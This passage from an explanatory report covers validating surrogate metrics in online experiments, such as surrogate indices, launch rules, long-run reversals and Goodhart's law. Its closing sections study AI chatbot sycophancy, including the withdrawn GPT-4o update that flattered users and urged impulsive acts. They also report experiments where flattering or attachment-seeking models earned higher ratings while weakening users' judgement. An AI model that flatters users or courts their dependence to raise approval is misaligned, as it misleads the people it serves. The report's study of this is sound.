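| Best single surrogate | −0.059 | 0.110 | −0.069 | 0.134 |
| Linear regression | −0.049 | 0.105 | −0.064 | 0.131 |
| Lasso | −0.051 | 0.104 | −0.054 | 0.101 |
| M-lasso | −0.050 | 0.102 | −0.064 | 0.127 |
| XGBoost | −0.057 | 0.115 | −0.060 | 0.113 |

The average effect in the trials was 0.105 standard deviations, and the index predicted only about half of that. The choice of method made little difference. The errors also varied a lot, and the RMSE was about as large as the average effect.

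Bernard and colleagues offer two explanations for the underestimates. The first is that some surrogates are missing. Deworming might raise adult income partly by keeping children in school, which the surveys recorded, and partly by improving their social and emotional skills, which the surveys may not have recorded. An index based on schooling would then capture only part of the gain.

The second explanation, that the index pulls its predictions towards the average, is less convincing. Correct predictions of the average outcome always vary less than actual outcomes, because they leave out luck. But if the surrogates captured the whole treatment effect, the difference between the two groups' average predictions would still be right.

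Surprisingly, adding earlier characteristics usually made the bias worse. Richer families may be more likely to send their children to both high school and university, so an index that ignores wealth exaggerates the effect of high school. This upward error probably cancelled part of the downward error from missing surrogates. Bernard and colleagues advise against relying on this cancellation, since two unrelated errors may not be similar in size.

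They also looked for signs that would tell an analyst in advance when the index will work, and found no reliable ones:

- Errors grew by about 0.009 standard deviations for each extra year between the surrogates and the outcome, but this wasn't statistically significant.
- Simple treatments, such as a cash transfer, had an average absolute error of 0.059, compared with 0.107 for complex ones, such as psychotherapy. With only 16 treatments, this difference wasn't significant either.
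- The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes in the training data ranged from 0.016 to 0.92, and had almost no relationship with the error in the estimated effect.

The last result matters most for a company, because predictive accuracy in old records is the easiest thing to check. An index that predicts retention from things the treatment doesn't change, such as how long someone has had an account, can be very accurate and still be useless for judging the treatment.

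The nine trials and the Netflix study used different standards, so the surrogate index's apparent failure in the first and apparent success in the second aren't directly comparable. The index's standard errors were on average 52% of those in the trials. Subtracting the M-lasso's average bias from the trials' average effect gives a rough index estimate of 0.105 − 0.050 = 0.055, which is also 52% of the trials' average effect. Significance depends on the ratio of an estimate to its standard error, which is about the same for the index as for the trials. An index that underestimates every effect by half might therefore do quite well by Netflix's standard. But an index would still mislead a charity comparing the benefit per dollar of two programs if it captured most of one program's effect and little of the other's.

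These trials probably aren't typical. Researchers tend to follow people for many years when the early effects are significant and expected to last, and such effects should be easier to forecast. The index may therefore do worse elsewhere.

### Why the simplest surrogate is hard to beat

Participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues had several reasons to find autosurrogates hard to beat. The outcome is often an average over the whole period, so the short-run measurement is part of it. An autosurrogate also doesn't need an estimate of how much a click is worth in retention, which confounding could distort. If effects stay roughly constant, or shrink by a similar proportion, the autosurrogate ranks changes correctly even when it gets their size wrong.

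It is also easy to explain. Managers usually want to know why a surrogate index rose in a test, and if the index has dozens of components, it may be impossible to tell them. The participants were generally sceptical of such "black box" indices for this reason. A slightly more accurate index may lead to worse decisions if nobody trusts it.

Sigerson and colleagues treat the Netflix result as an upper limit on what a more elaborate index could add, since only about 5% of the conclusions are left to correct. But in the reconstruction above, that 5% includes a third of the changes worth launching. Netflix's model also weighted each day's measurement separately, so it was more flexible than a plain seven-day average.

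Participants named several situations in which an autosurrogate does poorly:

- The outcome has no short-run version. A company that counts monthly active users can't observe that number in a seven-day test. Someone who visits every third week is an active user, but will usually look inactive.
- The outcome is rare, such as a travel booking. Suppose travellers book once every six months on average, at random times, and a change raises bookings by 5%. By the rule for test sizes given earlier, a six-month test needs about 6,400 users in each group to detect this, and a seven-day test needs about 166,000. Searches and saved hotels are more frequent signs of an intention to book.
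- Short-run revenue comes at the expense of engagement. More advertisements bring in money this week, and an autosurrogate for revenue leaves out the users who leave because of them.
- The product is new, or the change is radical. Early use then says little about habits that people haven't formed yet.

An autosurrogate also overestimates effects that fade, as it did in the California job-training program.

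### Cross-validating a launch rule

Companies usually decide what to launch with a rule that combines metrics and thresholds, such as "launch the version with the largest significant gain in clicks". *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* proposes scoring the whole rule by its cumulative returns, which are the total amount the main business metric would have gained if the company had used the rule in all its past tests.

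The simplest way to score a surrogate is to use it to pick the winning version in each past test, then add up the winners' measured gains in the long-run outcome. This overstates the total because of the winner's curse, since versions are more likely to be picked when luck has inflated their results. It can also favour the wrong surrogate when the errors in the surrogate and the long-run outcome are correlated. For example, if luck inflates both clicks and retention for the same version, a rule based on clicks is more likely to pick that version, and the inflated retention figure makes the choice look correct.

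Cross-validation uses different users to pick the winner and to measure its gain:

1. Randomly divide the users in each test into equal parts, say ten.
2. Apply the launch rule to nine of the parts and note which version it picks.
3. Measure that version's effect on the main metric in the tenth part.
4. Repeat until each part has been left out once, then average over all the parts and tests.

Suppose a company launches every change that has a positive measured effect on a proxy. True effects and noise follow bell curves centred on zero, and the true effects on either of two proxies have a variance of 1, with a noise variance of 4. The average gain per test is then

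$$0.4 \times \frac{\text{covariance of the true effects on the proxy and the main metric}}{\sqrt{\text{variance of the measured effects on the proxy}}}$$

The obvious method adds the covariance of the noise to the numerator. If the covariance of the true effects is 0.5 for return visits and 0.1 for clicks, and the covariance of the noise is 0.2 for return visits and 1.5 for clicks, the numerator is 0.7 for return visits and 1.6 for clicks. Clicks get the larger numerator even though the covariance of their true effects is smaller.

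| Average gain per test | Return visits | Clicks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 0.089 | 0.018 |
| Obvious method | 0.125 | 0.285 |
| Cross-validation, two parts | 0.067 | 0.013 |
| Cross-validation, ten parts | 0.085 | 0.017 |

The obvious method ranks clicks above return visits, although return visits are five times as valuable. As with the regression slope, running more tests of the same size wouldn't correct this. Cross-validation ranks the two metrics correctly but underestimates both gains, because it makes each decision with fewer users than the company would have. The estimates are about 25% too low when the users are split into two parts, and about 4% too low with ten.

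Netflix used this method on 123 past tests of product changes meant to increase engagement. It compared its existing rule, which required a significant gain in the old proxy, with two rules based on a new proxy. The first new rule was to launch the version with the largest significant gain in the new proxy. The second was to launch the version with the largest gain in the new proxy, as long as either proxy showed a significant gain. The second rule scored far higher than the first under the obvious method, but cross-validation showed little difference between them.

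Netflix estimated that the either-proxy rule would have produced 33% more gain in the main metric than the old rule. The p-value ranged from 0.07 to 0.09, depending on how many parts the team used. This evidence is suggestive, and the 33% may be somewhat too high because the team also tried several other rules. But switching rules was easy, so Netflix didn't need strong evidence to adopt the new one.

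The method assumes that launching one change doesn't alter the value of another, an assumption that fails if two teams test similar improvements. It also requires measuring the main metric in every test. Netflix could apply it to 123 tests, but a company that wants to score rules by their effect on month-six retention can use only the tests it ran for six months.

### How much a validation can detect

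Most companies have few long tests, so a good score may be luck. Suppose a surrogate gets the sign of the long-run effect right 70% of the time. In a dozen long tests, it has about a 25% chance of getting at least ten right, an observed accuracy of 83% or better.

Having more tests doesn't always help much. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) simulated attempts to confirm valid surrogates with 3, 10 or 25 studies of 50 people each. Success was most likely with many studies and little variation between them, but the amount of variation mattered more than the number of studies. When the variation was extreme, the chance of success fell to zero. A company may therefore learn more from ten tests of similar notifications than from 25 tests of unrelated changes, as long as it applies the surrogate only to notifications.

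Noise in the long-run results makes accuracy hard to measure too. If it's independent of the forecast error, the two add up:

$$\text{measured RMSE}^2 = \text{true RMSE}^2 + \text{standard error of the long-run result}^2$$

If the measured RMSE is 0.12 points and the long-run results have a standard error of 0.10, the true RMSE is √(0.0144 − 0.0100) = 0.07. Without this correction, a company might reject a decent surrogate. It might also accept a poor one if it treats "no significant difference between forecast and result" as proof of accuracy when the long test was too small to detect a difference. Sigerson and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Yang and others, in which targeting on a surrogate index gave similar results to targeting on the true outcome. The test comparing the two had little power, so the index may have been considerably worse.

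*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* measured how often a formal check detects a bad index. The check compares the index with a second estimate, which corrects the predictions using users whose long-run outcomes are already known. In simulated experiments with 10,000 users, a fifth of whom had known outcomes, the check detected the violation described earlier (a fifth of the effect bypassing the surrogate) only 14% of the time. That violation had already reduced the index's coverage to 68%.

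Even in larger experiments, the check can miss a bias big enough to make the index's intervals unreliable. With 10,000 users, coverage falls below 90% when about 9% of the effect bypasses the surrogate, but the share must reach 37% before the check detects it half the time. With 100,000 users, the figures are 3% and 16%. The check improves, but the intervals also get narrower, so a smaller bias is enough to push coverage below 90%.

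The same thing happened with real data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The index was off by about 25% and its 95% intervals contained the right answer only 7% of the time, but the check detected a problem in just 11% of random splits of the data. Passing such a check is therefore weak evidence that the index is sound, though failing it is good evidence that something is wrong.

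A surrogate is hardest to validate on harmful changes, because teams stop most of the obvious ones early. In the simulated company, making 10% of effects reverse sign raised the value lost by using the surrogate index from 40% to 55%, and the number of harmful launches from 0.23 to 3.16 per 200 experiments. If one change in ten reverses, a company with a dozen long tests has a 28% chance of seeing no reversals. The chance is higher if it has already stopped the worst changes. The company should report how many clearly harmful changes its validation included, and how many of them the surrogate correctly predicted to be harmful, separately from the overall score.

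## Changes whose short-run and long-run effects have opposite signs

A company may still make the right decision if a surrogate gets the size of an effect wrong, but an error in the sign leads it to launch a harmful change or drop a useful one. The practitioners convened by Sigerson and colleagues considered such reversals rare and thought that the public literature exaggerates them. Microsoft's experience seems to support this view. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, could not find a test in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other.

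### How rare reversals are

Microsoft's finding is narrower than it sounds because Kohavi and colleagues were looking for reversals caused by novelty or by users needing time to get used to a change. They also recommended abandoning tests that were significantly negative after a couple of weeks, and a company that does this will rarely see a loss turn into a gain.

The finding is better evidence against a common excuse for new features that start badly, which is that users will come round to them. Kohavi and colleagues show a graph from a test in which both groups had the same product. The estimated effect starts out negative and climbs for four days, so that a straight line through the points turns positive by day six. It climbs because the running estimate was noisy at first and then settled towards the true effect of zero. When a change does nothing, the first day's estimate has a 67%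 chance of falling outside the 95% range for the end of a three-week test.

The workshop's view rests on wider experience, but nobody has counted the cases. Suppose a company followed 100 launches for two years and found no reversals. The true rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. At that rate, a company with 1,000 launches a year could be making 30 harmful ones. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little public evidence this systematic. The Netflix study of 200 tests covers only 63 days, whereas two of the reversals described below come from results after one and two years.

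Some large effects do last. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that several platforms have kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years. These users spend less time on the platform and are less likely to stay than users whose feeds favour posts they are likely to click or comment on, and the gap persists. In a 2018 Facebook test of a mostly chronological feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling.

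Reversals are therefore probably rare among all product changes. But the overall rate includes thousands of changes to buttons and layouts, so it is a poor estimate of the risk in the few areas where the documented cases are concentrated.

### Quality that users notice slowly

Facebook's ranking formula includes "quality terms", which rank poor content lower. In an experiment called the minimal integrity holdout, the company removed some of these terms for a random group of users. The terms against clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show advertisements) made the most difference. After one month, the group was more active than other users by most measures, and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. From the first month alone, Facebook would have concluded that the quality terms reduced activity.

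YouTube saw the same pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group without the change.

The evidence for both cases is second-hand. Cunningham and colleagues take Facebook's one-month result from a leaked internal document and the two-year result from a book, and don't say how large the later decline was. YouTube's figures come from an insider's account in another book. The direction of the effects is believable, but these figures can't show how large a typical reversal is.

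Cunningham (2023) explains in *Ranking by Engagement* why ranking content by clicks can raise engagement at first but lower it later. A click measures how appealing something looks at that moment, and the articles with the most appealing headlines are often the most disappointing. One disappointment does the platform little harm, but after many, people visit less. The risk is lower for jokes and pictures, because users can judge them on sight.

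Cunningham separates low-quality content from "sensitive" content, such as nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics. Sensitive content often attracts clicks and also keeps people coming back, so a platform that demotes it may lose users in the long run too. The platform may still have good reasons to demote it, but it shouldn't expect watch time to recover as YouTube's did.

If a ranking rewards clickbait, publishers will produce more of it, which can make the long-run harm worse. A test that randomly assigns users to two rankings doesn't measure this effect, because both groups see posts from the same publishers. Even a two-year holdout may therefore underestimate the harm.

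In the YouTube case, the short-run and long-run metrics were the same, so even an autosurrogate had the wrong sign. By contrast, YouTube's switch in 2012 from maximizing clicks to maximizing watch time affected two separate metrics, with clicks falling at first and retention rising in the long run. A company can sometimes detect that kind of conflict within days by adding a better metric, but when the effect on a single metric changes sign over time, measuring that metric more precisely in week one doesn't help.

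### Lost trust in a search engine

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment on 2.2 million users in early 2011. Microsoft deliberately made search results worse for about half of them by using an older, less accurate ranking algorithm. For these users, a search for "yahoo email" might return the Yahoo homepage first, followed by two pages that were hardly relevant.

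For the first three days, the users with worse results made slightly more visits to the search engine. Their visits then declined, but the difference took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. They also made over 2% more distinct searches per visit on the first day, because they had to reword their questions. A company that counted searches as engagement would have thought the old algorithm was better.

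The average effect was small because most people rarely encountered a badly degraded result. Song and colleagues picked out about 450 searches whose results were much worse under the degraded algorithm, and followed some 10,000 users from both groups who first made one of these searches after the third week. Among users with the degraded algorithm, visits fell by about 5% within days, and the gap with the control group later reached 20%. Their number of distinct searches rose for about a week before falling below the control group's. They also used the search engine more for easier tasks, such as finding the address of a site they already knew, which rose from about 40% of their searches beforehand to as much as 64% by day 40.

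Part of the delay in the overall result comes from the time users take to encounter the problem. A flaw that affects one search in a thousand may take months to reach most users, even if each reacts within a week of seeing it.

Trust also returns slowly. Kohavi and colleagues describe a 47-day Bing test, perhaps the same one, after which the difference in visits took about three weeks to disappear. In another case, users hadn't fully recovered three months after a bug gave them a very bad experience. If a company reuses the same groups in its next test, the old harm will look like an effect of the new change. It can avoid this by randomly reassigning users.

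### Gains that drive users away

Kohavi and colleagues report that another Bing bug, which made search results worse, raised searches per user by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again when they didn't find what they wanted, and the ads became more attractive because the ordinary results were so poor. The paper gives no long-run measurement for this bug, so the eventual loss is an inference, though a safe one.

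The number of searches per month is a product of three terms:

$$\text{searches} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{visits}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{searches}}{\text{visit}}$$

Suppose a bug raises searches per visit by 12% and at first lowers visits per user by only 2%. Total searches rise by about 10% (1.12 × 0.98 ≈ 1.10). If visits per user eventually fall by 15%, total searches end up about 5% lower than without the bug. Bing therefore made visits per user a key part of its criterion for judging tests. Searches per visit are harder to interpret, because they can fall when people find the answer quickly or when they give up.

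Participants in the 2026 workshop described a similar problem in games, "hyper monetization". A game that pushes players harder to buy things earns more this month but less later, because some players leave. Part of the early revenue may also come from purchases players would have made anyway.

Notifications can drive users away too. *Notifications: why less is more* (Analytics at Meta, 2022) describes a Facebook test in which some users received only a few notifications. Their use of the app fell at first, but the company kept the test running for a year. Their usage gradually recovered, and by the end they were using Facebook more than the control group was.

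One likely cause is that people turn notifications off. Eugene Yan's *Push Notifications* points out that unwelcome messages can lead users to disable notifications or delete the app, and the company then permanently loses a way to reach those users. Suppose one notification a day brings in 0.20 visits per user, and two a day bring in 0.30. But each day, 0.5% of the users who get two a day turn notifications off for good.

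| Day | Users still receiving two a day | Visits per user, two a day | Visits per user, one a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 97% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 81 | 67% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 180 | 41% | 0.12 | 0.20 |

A seven-day test would show a gain of 45%, although the daily effect turns negative after day 81. If the company tracks total visits since the start, the early gains outweigh the later losses until about day 174. The share of people turning notifications off is a much earlier sign, since it reaches 3% in the first week.

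Extra notifications can also have a positive effect in the long run, as Pinterest's badges did (described earlier). Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement, when it chose them by how many extra visits they would cause instead of how many clicks they would get. These measures differ because people who open the app several times a day often click on notifications, but many of them would have visited anyway.

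### Purchases that move in time

A short pricing test can show an effect opposite in sign to the long-run effect even if no one loses trust or gets annoyed. Airbnb suggests prices to hosts, and the best price for a night depends on how many days ahead that night is. Le and Deng (2023), in *The Price is Right*, warn that this can bias a short test enough to reverse the sign, and they call the error lead-day bias.

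In an invented example, 100 nights become available every week in each group. At the old price of $100, guests book 40 of them early and 40 in the last few weeks. A new strategy cuts the early price to $80. Early bookings rise to 60, which leaves fewer nights to sell later at full price.

| Weekly revenue | Old prices | New prices, first week of the test | New prices, after several months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
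| Early bookings | 40 × $100 = $4,000 | 60 × $80 = $4,800 | 60 × $80 = $4,800 |
| Late bookings | 40 × $100 = $4,000 | 40 × $100 = $4,000 | 25 × $100 = $2,500 |
| Total | $8,000 | $8,800 | $7,300 |

The test starts with a gain of 10%, but the long-run effect is a loss of 9%. In the first week, the nights about to sell late had earlier been offered at the old early price, so the discount hasn't yet reduced the number left to sell. The company can avoid the error by following each night from the day it becomes available until the stay, and counting only nights that had the same pricing strategy throughout. This takes time, and Sigerson and colleagues note that Airbnb's pricing experiments typically last four months.

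Running a pricing test for longer won't correct every error, however. Johari, Page and colleagues (2023) show in *Price Experimentation and Interference* that the estimated effect on profit can have the wrong sign because the two groups compete for the same customers. If half of the listings raise their prices, guests can switch to the other half, so the increase seems to lose more bookings than it would if every listing raised its price. Using published estimates from Airbnb, they find that the sign could be wrong often enough to concern practitioners.

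### When teams optimize the surrogate

A surrogate that worked in past tests can also fail because of how teams respond to it. For example, the team described earlier sends a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 used to rise when people liked the product more, but now it also rises because of the notification.

That team wanted to predict activity on day 60. Because 60 isn't a multiple of seven, comparing the forecast with the result would expose the problem. If the company had chosen day 63 instead, the notification would have raised activity that day too, and the surrogate would have passed this comparison.

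The relationship can even change sign while users respond exactly as before. Suppose a change raises day-7 activity by $g + b$, where $g$ comes from making the product more useful and $b$ comes from reminders. The useful part carries over fully to day 60, but reminders annoy people, so the effect on day 60 is $g - 0.5b$. If the two parts are unrelated across changes, the slope of day-60 effects on day-7 effects is

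$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g) - 0.5\operatorname{Var}(b)}{\operatorname{Var}(g) + \operatorname{Var}(b)}$$

In past tests both variances were 1, so the slope was 0.5/2 = +0.25 and day-7 activity was a useful surrogate. If the team then discovers that reminders are the easiest way to raise day-7 activity, and the variance of $b$ grows to 9, the slope becomes −3.5/10 = −0.35. This can happen even when the team acts in good faith, because a team that tries a hundred ideas and keeps those with the best day-7 results will also tend to keep the ones with a large $b$.

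This is a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. Some targets can still be useful, because the damage depends on how easily a team can raise the metric without improving the outcome. For example, it is much easier to prompt one visit on day 7 than to get people to come back unprompted for a month.

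Companies can reduce the incentive by using different metrics for launches and for team goals. Cunningham and colleagues describe platforms that decide on launches after one or two weeks but set team goals over 6 to 12 months, measured against a holdout group. If the goal is retention, a team gains little from a trick that works only on day 7. The workshop participants also warned that surrogates learned from old notification tests can become outdated, so companies need to check the surrogate regularly against recent tests.

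### Warning signs before a launch

| Warning sign | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The change weakens a quality filter, or promotes items that get more clicks but worse ratings | Measure quality directly before launch, and keep a holdout for at least a year |
| People do more to complete the same task, such as searching again | Require that the success rate and visits per user don't fall, and run the test for more than two weeks |
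| Revenue rises because of more advertisements, higher prices or more pressure to buy | Require that visits and retention don't fall, and keep a holdout |
| More people turn off notifications, unsubscribe or delete the app | Require that the share of users the company can still reach doesn't fall, and extend the test |
| Customers can buy earlier or later, or stock is limited | Run the test until the whole purchase period has passed |
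| The gain appears only on the day or in the action that the surrogate counts | Measure other days and unprompted visits, and keep a holdout |
| A change that improves quality or reduces interruptions lowers activity at first | Extend the test before dropping the change |

For a metric that must not fall, the company has to decide in advance how large a loss it can accept. Requiring only that the metric show no significant fall is too weak, because if the 95% interval for the effect on visits per user runs from −0.9% to +0.3%, the fall isn't significant, but the change may still be losing almost 1% of visits. With a limit of 0.2%, the company would launch only if the whole interval were above −0.2%. Running the test longer may not narrow the interval enough. Kohavi and colleagues found that the interval for visits per user at Bing hardly narrowed over 31 days, because differences between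 users grew along with the number of users. For such a metric, the company has to include more users per day.

Direct measures of quality can respond much faster. In the test with worse search results, the share of successful searches (those where the user clicked a result and stayed for over 30 seconds) fell immediately, while visits took almost two weeks to respond. For a feed, a company can use paid raters or ask users whether a particular post was worth their time. Questions about satisfaction with the whole platform are less useful, because most ranking changes affect the answers too little for a test to detect, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

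The last row of the table conflicts with Microsoft's advice to stop tests that are significantly negative after a couple of weeks. That advice is sensible for most changes, but it would have ended YouTube's test of demoting tabloid-style videos before the recovery. Suppose 2% of all negative results eventually turn positive, compared with 25% for changes that improve quality. A company would need to extend about 50 negative tests to find one reversal, but only about four if it extended only tests of quality changes. To avoid excusing every disappointing result this way, the team should write down before the test why it expects an early loss and which measure should improve first. If that measure hasn't improved after a few weeks, the company can stop the test.

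## User feedback and engagement as surrogates in tests of AI products

A company can run an A/B test on a new AI model just as it would on a new feed ranking. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such tests for ChatGPT. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between two answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. A company can also count how often users ask the model to regenerate an answer. With a coding assistant, it can measure how much of the suggested code programmers accept and how much of that code remains later.

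| Metric | Long-run outcome it stands for | Likeliest way the link breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs up or down | The answer was right, and acting on it helped | Users click before they find out, and an answer that agrees with them feels right |
| Few regenerated answers | Answers that met the user's need | Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for another |
| Return visits | Lasting benefit | People also return out of habit or attachment, or because the first answer didn't solve the problem |
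| Accepted code | Working software, finished sooner | Programmers accept code before they find its bugs, or only as a draft to rewrite |
| Code still present later | Sound code that others can maintain | Code also survives when nobody looks at it again |

Thumbs ratings have a further weakness, because most users never click them. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 answers satisfy the user, 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, and 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. That gives 18 clicks up and 10 down, or 64% positive. If a new model satisfies the same number of users but has a more charming manner, so that 4% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, the score rises to 36 out of 46, or 78%. Thumbs-down clicks stay at 10 per 1,000 answers, so that figure is safer here, unless charm also discourages complaints. Asking a random sample of users for a rating would be better still, if most of them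 answer.

In GitHub's study *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) tested code survival as a metric for Copilot, the company's coding assistant. They compared usage records with a survey of about 2,000 developers, counting how many suggestions developers accepted and how many remained unchanged or nearly unchanged up to ten minutes later. The acceptance rate matched developers' sense of their own productivity better than survival did. But those self-reports may be unreliable, because developers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. The researchers didn't check either metric against a later outcome, such as defects or whether the code was in use months afterwards.

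### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began withdrawing the update the following Monday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

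The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During training, several such signals score the model's answers to prompts, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

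The tests before launch mostly looked good. OpenAI's offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts, covering areas including mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In the live experiment, users seemed to like the new model, though neither account gives the size of the gain or the length of the test. Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had some doubts. Some thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. The company launched the model because of the users' response and later called this "the wrong call".

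The live experiment was a weak check because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it by the same kind of rating. Approval was likely to rise whether or not the answers had improved. A company that trains on one metric needs a different one, not used in training, to find out whether the model improved.

OpenAI never measured whether short-term approval harms users in the long run, though the episode is sometimes treated as proof that it does. The company acted within three days, based on early usage, user feedback and internal signals, so nobody knows how retention or well-being would have looked after six months. The case does show that a live experiment can come out positive for a model whose behaviour the company itself finds unacceptable. The full launch probably exposed the problem so quickly because people could show each other the worst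 answers, which don't stand out in an average of clicks.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the live metrics look good. The company also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and in some cases run an "alpha" phase in which volunteers give direct feedback.

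These rules seem sensible, but a tester's unease is also a surrogate, and one correct warning doesn't show how often such warnings are right. If testers are uneasy about every third update and most of those updates are fine, the rule will block many improvements. A company could record each doubt before launch and later check whether it was right. OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which should help only with harms that users eventually notice.

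### Approval of flattering answers

Several randomized experiments have since measured both users' approval of flattering models and an outcome that approval is supposed to stand in for. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people talked with a model about a real conflict from their past, and the model either endorsed or criticized what they had done. Those whose actions were endorsed rated the answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

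Nobody had established who was at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Two further experiments avoid this problem by having 1,605 people imagine themselves in disputes where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. The flattering reply raised their conviction that they were right by 43–62% and cut their willingness to make amends by 21–28%. In letters to the other person, 50% of the flattered group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other group.

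All of these outcomes come from the same session as the ratings, and most are intentions. The comparison model also disapproved of the user, so part of the gap may come from its criticism rather than the other model's flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks, comparing a flattering model with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Other groups got a model that challenged them, or no AI. Participants who were given a model had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas.

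Users of the flattering model rated it more helpful throughout, felt better after talking to it, and intended more strongly to act on its advice. But they ended up less satisfied with their real social life than users of the neutral model (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, and were no more open to being wrong. The difference in satisfaction is small, the measure was exploratory, and the researchers chose dilemmas in which uncritical support could be harmful. The study therefore gives only modest evidence that flattery did harm, but stronger evidence that ratings overstated its value, since the higher ratings came with none of the wider benefits the researchers looked for.

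In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model and choose one to continue with. The flattering model was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company could ask users the same questions in its own side-by-side tests. If a new model wins mainly because users feel understood, the win is weak evidence about the quality of its advice.

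### Warmth, attachment and return visits

Friendly models raise a slightly different problem, because users may keep coming back to something they enjoy less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, with 2,028 British adults who talked to a model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to vary how "relationship-seeking" it was, from cold and formal at one extreme to joking, claiming feelings and confiding in the user at the other.

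In the first session, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because users tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. A one-session test would have overstated the lasting advantage almost threefold. Users also preferred moderate warmth to the most extreme warmth.

Warmth increased attachment, however. Users of the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended than users of the cold versions, by 6 points on average, and the gap grew over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. Yet after four weeks the two groups did not differ in emotional and social health. About 23% of all participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, and warmth made this pattern more common, with one additional case for every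 23 people. Such users could raise a company's retention figures while getting less out of each visit. However, the trial required daily conversations, so it measured attachment and intentions but not whether users would return voluntarily.

The most direct evidence on return visits comes from an experiment that blocked people's access to AI assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They blocked one group's access to more than 30 AI assistants for 14 days, and the other group's for one day. By a retention metric, these people were ideal customers, and two weeks without a visit would be a serious loss. But the longer break made them slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and they saw more people in person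 while spending about as much time working. Two weeks after the study, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 who answered the follow-up.

The assistants weren't necessarily bad for them overall. Emotional state and general well-being didn't change measurably during the break, and the study didn't measure the quality of people's work. The sample also left out anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and those people may benefit from it most. Still, the result shows that frequent use can have a downside that doesn't appear in any usage metric. Some participants explained the change by saying they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI.

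Following users over time gives weaker evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being about a year later among users of Character.AI, a companion service. But unhappy people may turn to companions more, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found that both loneliness and socializing fell. Every group used a chatbot, so these changes could have come from holidays or the season. An ordinary A/B test also lacks a group that goes without the product, so it can't detect a harm that both versions cause equally.

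### Ratings before and after acting on an answer

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually records a first impression, but its meaning changes if the user has already acted on the answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, shows the difference in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers used an AI classifier to find conversations that could weaken a user's own judgement by encouraging false beliefs, making moral judgements for the user, or taking over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common, encouraging false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations.

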